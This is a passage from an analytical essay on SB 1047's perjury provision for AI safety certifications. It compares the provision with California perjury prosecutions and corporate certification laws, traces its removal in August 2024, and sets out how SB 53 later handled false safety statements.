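Joshua Marquis, a district attorney in Oregon, thought that jurors might also be unwilling to convict people who lied to defend themselves, and that they half expect a white lie on behalf of a boyfriend or girlfriend. Prosecutors often have an easier option than a perjury charge. If a defendant lies about complying with his probation, Pollack said, they can charge him with violating it.

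An SB 1047 certification would have raised only some of these difficulties. A chief technology officer signing an annual report has weeks to consider the wording and lawyers to help her, so she could hardly claim that a clever question had confused her. Jurors would probably have felt less sympathy for an executive protecting a product launch than for a mother trying to keep her child. Vague language would have been at least as big a problem, though, since "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk" are no clearer than "domestic violence". The state would again have had an easier option, because the Attorney General could have sued the company without proving what anyone believed.

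Politics can also deter prosecutors. When a former spokeswoman for Eric Garcetti, then mayor of Los Angeles, wanted him charged with perjury, Laurie Levenson of Loyola Law School thought it unlikely. In remarks republished in Loyola Marymount University's *Mayor Garcetti’s Former Top Spokeswoman Wants Him Charged With Perjury*, she called the standards for filing such a charge "extremely exacting" and said prosecutors would tend to shy away because the accusation was part of an attempt to block his appointment as an ambassador. Prosecutors might have been similarly cautious about an accusation against the head of a famous AI company, at least in ordinary times.

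### False applications and other written statements

Barry Melton, a defence lawyer in Lake County, told the ABA Journal that most of the perjury cases he had handled concerned welfare fraud. The magazine described such cases as "relatively cut-and-dried" compared with custody disputes. Californians complete benefit applications under penalty of perjury, so an applicant who hides a job commits perjury as well as fraud.

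The Orange County grand jury unsealed several such indictments in early 2017. One woman faced one count of obtaining aid by misrepresentation and four counts of "perjury by false application for aid", according to the prosecutors' news release, reproduced in New Santa Ana's *The O.C. Grand Jury indicts three women on charges of welfare fraud* (2017). Another had allegedly received $5,295 in food stamps without disclosing her job as a nanny, which paid $37,076. The Orange County District Attorney's Office had a Public Assistance Division and a telephone line for tips, according to its *Grand Jury Unseals Indictments on Welfare Fraud and Perjury Charges*.

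In 2002, Los Angeles prosecutors charged 26 people with welfare fraud totaling at least $1 million, and many of them also faced other charges, including perjury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *D.A.'s Office Charges 26 in Welfare Fraud Totaling $1 Million* (2002).

Courts have allowed prosecutors to charge welfare fraud and perjury together. Byers had drawn benefits from Los Angeles County while living in San Bernardino County, and a trial court convicted her of both crimes. She argued on appeal that the state had to choose between the charges. The California Courts of Appeal (2015) upheld both convictions but put the perjury sentence on hold because she could be punished only once. In a case like hers, the perjury charge gives prosecutors a second way to win a conviction but doesn't necessarily add to the time served.

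Other perjury cases also involved written statements, including Alfred Flores's licence application and the Lake County probation reports. CalCoastNews' *Former SLO County narcotics officer arrested for perjury* (2015) reported that in July 2015 the Attorney General's office charged a former investigator for the San Luis Obispo County district attorney, who had allegedly lied in a search warrant affidavit.

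Prosecutors also charge people over spoken testimony, as the custody case showed. Some defendants have been law enforcement officials. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Sheriff's Deputy Charged With Perjury* (2021) announced a charge against a deputy who allegedly lied under oath about finding a gun in a car. Courthouse News reported that the state Attorney General had charged Mark Peterson, the district attorney of Contra Costa County, with 12 perjury-related counts and grand theft over about $66,000 of campaign money.

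This evidence isn't enough to calculate a percentage, because Melton was one lawyer in one small county and prosecutors' news releases are a poor sample of their work. But the examples show that a false form is an ordinary basis for a perjury charge in California. This is unsurprising, because the form records exactly what the defendant said, and payroll or licensing records often show that the statement was false and that the defendant must have known it.

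The factual parts of the SB 1047 certification, such as whether a company had run a certain test, would have been as easy to check as the facts on a food-stamp form. But food-stamp applicants don't have to make a judgement like the officer's that her safeguards were reasonable. An executive who lied about a plain fact could therefore have taken the least comfort from the general rarity of perjury charges, while the welfare cases are no precedent for convicting one who misjudged a risk.

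### Certifications by company executives

Welfare claimants are not much like technology executives, so laws that require executives to certify information offer a better comparison. The best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. California has since introduced a closer example. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, proposed new rules in November 2024, two months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The agency's *Notice Publication/Regulations Submission* (2025) shows that the state approved them in September 2025.

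| Filing | Who certifies | What they certify | Longest prison or jail term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 annual certification (July 2024 text) | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, with an account of possible critical harms | 4 years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Chief executive and chief financial officer | That a financial report meets legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances | 10 years, or 20 if wilful |
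| California cybersecurity audit | Executive responsible for the audit | That the company completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor | 4 years |
| California privacy risk assessment | Executive responsible for the assessments | That the company carried out the assessments and that the information submitted is true | 4 years |

Sarbanes-Oxley created a separate crime of false certification instead of relying on perjury law. Its penalties are much heavier than California's for perjury, but they too apply only to an executive who knows that the report falls short. Ramaswamy's letter for a16z objected that SB 1047 would make officers swear to matters of judgement. Whether accounts "fairly present" a company's finances is also partly a matter of judgement, and executives have been certifying it under Sarbanes-Oxley for more than twenty years. But they have detailed accounting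 standards and professional auditors to help them, and AI safety had nothing comparable in 2024.

The law's most famous trial suggests that heavy penalties do not make knowledge easier to prove. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though several of his former finance chiefs had admitted their part in a huge accounting fraud and testified that he knew about it.

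The privacy rules resemble SB 1047 more closely, because they involve a California regulator, technical risks and the ordinary crime of perjury. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* confirms that both kinds of filing include a certification under penalty of perjury. The person certifying must belong to the company's executive management team, be directly responsible for compliance, and know enough about the audit or assessment to provide accurate information. An executive who certified while knowing nothing about it would also be making a false statement about her own knowledge.

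The audit rules alone cover far more companies than SB 1047 would have. According to *California’s Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Skadden, they apply to businesses with more than $25 million in annual revenue that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households. They also apply to any business that earns half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Many startups that could not have afforded to develop a covered model could meet one of these tests.

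But these executives must swear to something much narrower. Mondaq's *Preparing for CCPA's Proposed Article 10 Risk Assessments and Certification Mandates* quotes the May 2025 draft's wording for risk assessments, which has the executive attest that the business carried out its assessments and declare that the information submitted is "true and correct". That information consists of items such as the number of assessments and the categories of personal data involved. The executive doesn't have to swear that the company's security is adequate or describe what might go wrong. The Agency had originally planned to collect abridged versions of the assessments and to have a board member sign a certification about each audit, but it dropped both requirements.

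The comparison therefore supports a point on each side of the argument over SB 1047. Wiener was right that official paperwork commonly carries a penalty of perjury, and California has since extended it to many company executives. But Ramaswamy's point also holds, because swearing to an account of a product's possible dangers would have been unusual. When another California agency designed a sworn filing about technological risk, it limited the oath almost entirely to facts.

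Lawyers do not always respond to a threat of perjury by writing more. Ramaswamy had predicted that lawyers would tell their clients to list every risk they could think of, but for the privacy filings, Ridgway and colleagues recommended an accurate submission "without volunteering detail that invites unnecessary scrutiny". The situations differ somewhat, because leaving a known danger out of an SB 1047 certification could have been a crime, while companies are not asked about dangers in the privacy filing. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), advised companies to choose the executives who will certify their audits and make sure that they know enough "to do so accurately". This precaution is sensible, and presumably what legislators want a perjury penalty to encourage.

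No one knows yet how often prosecutors will enforce these certifications, because the first filings aren't due until April 2028. Companies with less than $100 million in revenue have until 2029 or 2030 for their first audits. The Agency also decided that risk-assessment submissions no longer need a signature, although Skadden's guide still describes them as signed. California's standard jury instruction on written perjury requires the defendant to have signed the document, so a prosecutor might first have to persuade a court that entering a name on the Agency's website counts as signing.

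### The argument from rarity

If SB 1047 had become law with its July wording, perjury cases over certifications would probably have been very rare. Only a handful of companies would have filed certifications, prosecutors would have needed strong evidence of what a particular officer knew, and they could have left the matter to the Attorney General's civil lawyers. Even an executive who lied might well have avoided a perjury conviction. A lawyer could fairly have told a founder that the practical risk of jail was remote.

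It would have been harder to say how remote the risk of prosecution was under SB 1047. The impression that perjury is rarely charged comes mostly from courtrooms, where witnesses contradict each other every day and nobody has time to investigate. An SB 1047 certification would have been one of only a few, signed by a prominent person and sent to an office whose job was to review it. After a disaster, investigators would have read it among the first documents. How often prosecutors charge witnesses in custody disputes is weak evidence of what they would do about a false certification after a disaster.

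A law can also be more worrying when it is rarely enforced. EBSCO states that perjury laws are often enforced for revenge, for political advantage, or to punish a suspect who is difficult to convict of anything else. If that is even partly true, the few people charged are not simply those who told the worst lies, which gives some support to those who feared an ambitious prosecutor.

Supporters of the bill risked weakening their own case for a criminal penalty if they overemphasized how rarely perjury is prosecuted. If hardly anyone is charged, the threat may not do much to keep executives honest. Brookings accepted this, writing that removing the penalty "might not make much difference" because convictions were so rare. That is plausible for an executive who calculates the odds, though some people may take more care over a document simply because it mentions perjury.

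How often California prosecutes perjury does not determine what would have been a crime under SB 1047. An officer who knowingly lied in a certification would have committed a felony, but one who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have. If the bill had made honest mistakes a crime, founders would have been entitled to object even if the state rarely enforced it.

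## How was the perjury provision removed, and what took its place?

State Senator Scott Wiener removed the perjury provision from SB 1047 in a package of amendments that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved on 15 August 2024. A senior officer would still have had to sign a yearly document about the company's compliance, but no longer under penalty of perjury. Wiener said a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. The final text supports his argument less than he suggested, because the bill's main fines no longer applied to a lie unless it came with actual harm or an imminent threat to the public.

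### The amendments of 15 August

Wiener put the removal of perjury first in his press release about the amendments, and announced that the bill now contained no criminal penalties. His reasons were that critics had "misrepresented this provision" and that the threat of civil penalties was enough to discourage companies from lying to the state. He did not concede that honest developers had ever been at risk. Brookings took a similar view in September, writing that the changes accommodated opposition generated by "some of these misconceptions".

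Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, summarised the whole package in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Several other changes affected what an officer would have signed, or what could have happened if it was wrong:

- "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" as the standard of safety.
- The Attorney General could seek the bill's main fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
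- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. The Attorney General would receive companies' documents, and an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, would update the computing thresholds, write safety guidance and regulate auditors.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties under the bill.
- Developers had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with sensitive passages blacked out.
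- Developers had to record their specific tests before releasing a model, and no longer had to specify them before training it.

The fine-tuning rule addressed a fair complaint that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The rule on tests addressed the practical problem that a company can't always know before training which tests it will need.

The amended text appeared on 19 August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists one more amended version, dated 22 August, and then the enrolled bill of 3 September, the final text sent to the governor. The enrolled bill does not contain the perjury wording.

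Newspapers and trade publications reported the removal promptly. The Los Angeles Times covered it the day after the vote in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (Waters, 2024) listed it first among the major changes. Anyone writing about the bill in late August could easily have known that the provision was gone.

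### Who asked for the change?

Press accounts tended to credit the amendments to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, described removing the perjury threat as part of the company's contribution.

Anthropic did ask for the perjury provision to be removed, in a letter of 23 July from Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) proposed removing "mentions of criminal penalties or legal terms like 'perjury'", which it called inessential to the bill's main objectives. This was one of nine items listed as minor changes. Anthropic cared much more about ending fines for companies whose models had done no harm, and about abolishing the Frontier Model Division. Dempsey did not claim that an honest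 developer could go to jail, or that anyone could go to jail for a customer's misuse.

Other companies had attacked the provision much more fiercely. Jaikumar Ramaswamy's letter for a16z and the NVCA's letter to Wicks both arrived in the two weeks before the vote. But Anthropic's letter was easier to act on, because Anthropic had made specific proposals and promised to support the bill if legislators adopted all of them. Wiener had complained in July that neither a16z nor Y Combinator had sent him a detailed proposal.

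Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic. But he said he dropped the perjury provision because opponents had misrepresented it, and the company he had accused of doing so was not Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that the jail claim had made the provision hard to defend and Anthropic's letter made it easier to drop. It is unclear from the public documents which mattered more.

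Anthropic seems to have attached little importance to the change afterwards. In a second letter, on 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei discussed the bill's remaining advantages and problems in some detail without mentioning perjury.

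### The statement of compliance

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced the July certifications with a "statement of compliance". The two are very similar apart from the penalty.

| | July certifications | Statement of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Under penalty of perjury | Yes | No |
| Who signs each year | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The same |
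| Who signs within 30 days of first release | Not specified | Chief technology officer or someone more senior |
| Content of the yearly document | Compliance, possible critical harms, the protocol's weaknesses and the officer's checks; from 2028, the audit report | The same, without the audit report |
| Content of the document due after release | Compliance only | The same as the yearly document |
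| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

The officer still had to make the forecasts Ramaswamy had objected to, assessing which critical harms her company's model might reasonably cause and how likely its safety protocol was to fail. A careful lawyer might still have advised her to list more dangers than necessary, but less urgently, since she no longer risked a perjury charge for leaving one out.

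The amendments also fixed two faults in the July text. A company could no longer choose a junior manager to sign the first document, and the signer now had space to explain how they had checked the company's compliance. Both changes would have made the July version fairer to honest officers, but legislators made them only when they removed the perjury penalty.

The new standard of care made the statement easier to sign honestly. Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, so an officer can judge it largely by what her company did. "Reasonable assurance" had depended more on judging whether the protocol would work. Some difficulty remained because the officer was still vouching that the model posed no "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

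The enrolled text has neither the digest's line about perjury nor the clause on the cost of new crimes, so the drafters evidently concluded that the final bill created no new crime.

### False statements in the final bill

Reporters described the amendment much as Wiener had. Waters wrote that the bill "now imposes only civil penalties for false statements to authorities", and Fortune (2024) reported on 26 August that it proposed a civil penalty, not a criminal one, for lying to the government. The enrolled bill has no fine for developers who lie, though readers of these reports could reasonably have expected one.

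The amended bill barred a developer from making "false or materially misleading statements" about its safety and security protocol in a way that violated any state law, including the unfair competition law. This rule was already in the July text, so it did not replace the perjury provision. It also added little to existing law, because a false statement broke the rule only if it also broke another law.

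The fines were the larger problem. Under the July text, a company that filed a false certification would have been an obvious target for the bill's percentage fine, even if nobody had been harmed. Under the final text, that fine applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A separate fine covered breaches of the whistleblower section, which contained the rule on false statements, but only if the breach also violated the Labor Code. Lying to the Attorney General about safety tests would not normally violate it.

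The same package of amendments therefore removed both the criminal penalty and the main civil penalty for a lie that caused no harm. Wiener presented the civil penalty as a substitute for the criminal one.

A company that lied about a dangerous model could still have been fined, but for releasing the model rather than for lying. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an officer hid test results showing that her company's model gave instructions for making a nerve agent, and the company released the model. The release would itself have violated the bill, and the Attorney General could have argued that it was an imminent threat. If the model had cost just over $100 million to train, the fine could have reached about $10 million. The company would have owed the same amount for the release if the officer had told the truth.

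Now suppose the officer falsely stated that the company had run all its tests, and the model turned out to be harmless. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order the company to run the tests and file an accurate statement, and could have recovered legal costs. In his letter to Newsom, Amodei criticized the bill for letting the Attorney General keep "broad authority" to seek such orders before any harm occurred. An unfair competition claim might also have led to a fine, but of at most $2,500 per violation, a trivial sum for a company able to train a covered model.

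The bill treated auditors more strictly than developers. An outside auditor could not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in a report on a developer's compliance, and the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for it even if no one had been harmed. The provision setting the amounts seems to cross-reference the wrong paragraph, but it capped the total for related violations at $10 million. An auditor could thus have been fined specifically for lying about a company's safety tests, but the bill set no such fine for a company that told the Attorney General the same lie. There is no obvious reason for this difference, and it may have been an oversight.

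Anthropic had not asked for this result. Dempsey's letter proposed that, before any harm occurred, the state could enforce the law only on a few matters, including "companies making materially false statements" about their safety protocols. If legislators had followed that proposal closely, a company could have been fined for lying before its model hurt anyone. The final bill was more lenient on this point than Anthropic's proposed amendments, which had supposedly weakened it.

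### Criminal laws that would still have applied

Even without the perjury provision in SB 1047, a developer who lied to the Attorney General could still have faced penalties under other laws. The enrolled bill stated that its enforcement section did not limit other laws and that its duties were in addition to those under existing law. Calvin's overview of the amendments described the statements of compliance as conforming with "existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency", though he did not identify that law.

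Section 115 of the California Penal Code is one law that might have applied to false statements filed under the amended bill. It makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged "instrument," typically something like a forged property deed, for filing in a public office. A company's statement about the safety of an AI model is less obviously an "instrument," and a court would have had to decide. If it was one, an officer who knowingly filed a false statement could have faced a felony charge.

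This law also requires the person to know that the document is false, so an honest officer would have had little to fear from it. Prosecutors could also have used it under the July text, so the perjury provision may have partly duplicated an existing crime. Perjury would still have been the simpler charge, because a certification "under penalty of perjury" was indisputably the kind of document that perjury law covers.

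Wiener correctly stated that the bill contained no criminal penalties, but someone who deliberately lied in a statement of compliance might still have been prosecuted.

### Did the change matter?

Brookings described the replacement as "California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government" and expected the change to make little practical difference. That expectation was reasonable for honest developers, who mainly benefited by worrying less and spending less on legal advice.

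The difference was larger for a dishonest officer, who would no longer have risked a perjury conviction herself. Brookings also did not specify what civil liability it meant. If it meant a substantial fine under SB 1047 for a false statement alone, the final text contains no such fine.

Wiener's view that a civil penalty is a good deterrent is more convincing for the most serious cases. In a civil suit, the Attorney General would not have had to prove what an officer believed, and the standard of proof would have been lower than in a criminal trial. If a company hid a dangerous model, a fine for the company would therefore have been more likely than a conviction for its officer.

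Other parts of the final bill would have made lies easier to discover. The bill required yearly outside audits starting in 2026, two years earlier than in the July text, and the auditor had to record any failures to comply. It protected employees, including corporate officers, from retaliation if they reported suspected violations to the Attorney General. It also required companies to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting false or misleading statements about the safety protocol.

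The amendments probably weakened the bill's deterrence against deliberate lying a little, and the lack of a fine mattered more than the removal of the perjury provision. A modest civil penalty for any knowingly false statement of compliance would have restored most of that deterrence without reviving the argument about jail.

The concession won over few opponents. Anthropic moved from opposing the bill as written to cautiously favouring it, but Crouse reported at the end of August that Google and Meta disapproved of it and a16z loudly opposed it. Russell Wald of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI dismissed the amendments as "more about optics than substance". He complained that they did little for universities and open-source developers, for whom the perjury provision had never been the main problem.

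### The jail claim after 15 August

Dated examples of opponents saying that the amended bill could send developers to jail are hard to find. On 19 August, two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly, Robert Rivas, urging him not to pass the bill. They did not mention perjury or prison. They acknowledged that Wiener had made "great improvements", but still objected that the science of AI safety was too immature to legislate on, that the bill would discourage companies from publishing their models, and that Congress was the right body to act.

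Chamber of Progress's web page is weak evidence that the trade group knowingly repeated the claim after the perjury provision was gone. The group's statement that "the bill text is clear" about perjury stopped being true when the amended text appeared on 19 August. But the page is undated, and it also quotes a test for hazardous capabilities that legislators had removed in June, so it may be an old page that nobody updated.

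Supporters of the bill helped keep the claim in circulation by rebutting it. In *Lies and deception*, written after the amendments, Lovely quoted Y Combinator's sentence about jail and called it "flatly untrue". He mentioned that "reasonable care" had replaced "reasonable assurance", but not that the perjury provision Y Combinator's letter complained about was gone, which would have been a much simpler answer. A reader could have thought the provision was still in the bill.

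Lovely was also a little unfair to a16z. He wrote that the firm warned of criminal liability but didn't mention that it applied only to people who intentionally lie. That was true of the interview with Anjney Midha, but the introduction on the same page tied the risk of jail to misrepresenting a model's capabilities.

Brookings was still correcting the claim six weeks after Wiener announced the removal. Unlike Lovely, it told readers that the penalty had been replaced.

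### The veto message

Newsom did not mention perjury, prison or criminal liability when he vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) described the bill as requiring safeguards against catastrophic harm and stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

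By then the bill contained no criminal penalty. The jail claim may have influenced him indirectly, by helping to turn founders and investors against the bill over the summer, but he did not give it as a reason.

### SB 53 and false statements about safety

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier AI, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then used its recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

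SB 53 has no perjury provision and does not require an officer to certify the company's compliance every year. It relies mostly on public disclosure. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is similar to SB 1047's safety and security protocol. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

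The law also bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill in nearly its final form. The largest developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The rule covers statements to the public as well as to the state, so it is broader than SB 1047's certifications, which went only to a government office.

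SB 53's prohibition does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". SB 1047 had lacked such an exception since June 2024. The sponsors of SB 53 accepted it late in the process, as one of several amendments meant to satisfy opponents.

The exception protects less than perjury law does, because the statement must be reasonable as well as honest. The officer who signed without checking anything because her head of safety had told her the tests were complete would not have been guilty of perjury under SB 1047 if she believed him. Under SB 53, her company could be liable for publishing the same false claim if relying on his word was unreasonable. An officer who sided with three of her five experts would be in a better position, since a company can reasonably follow the majority of its advisers, though it would be wise not to describe their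 view as unanimous.

The consequences are much milder, however. SB 53 imposes only civil penalties, and the same late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, that is 0.2% of revenue. Senator Scott Wiener's office also emphasised that the law created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

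SB 53 is therefore closer to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024 than the final SB 1047 was. It lets the state act against a false safety statement before anyone is hurt, but leaves companies largely free to decide what their safety plans contain. Anthropic supported the new bill. Chamber of Progress opposed it, as it had SB 1047, but SB 53 required no sworn certification on which to base a warning about perjury.
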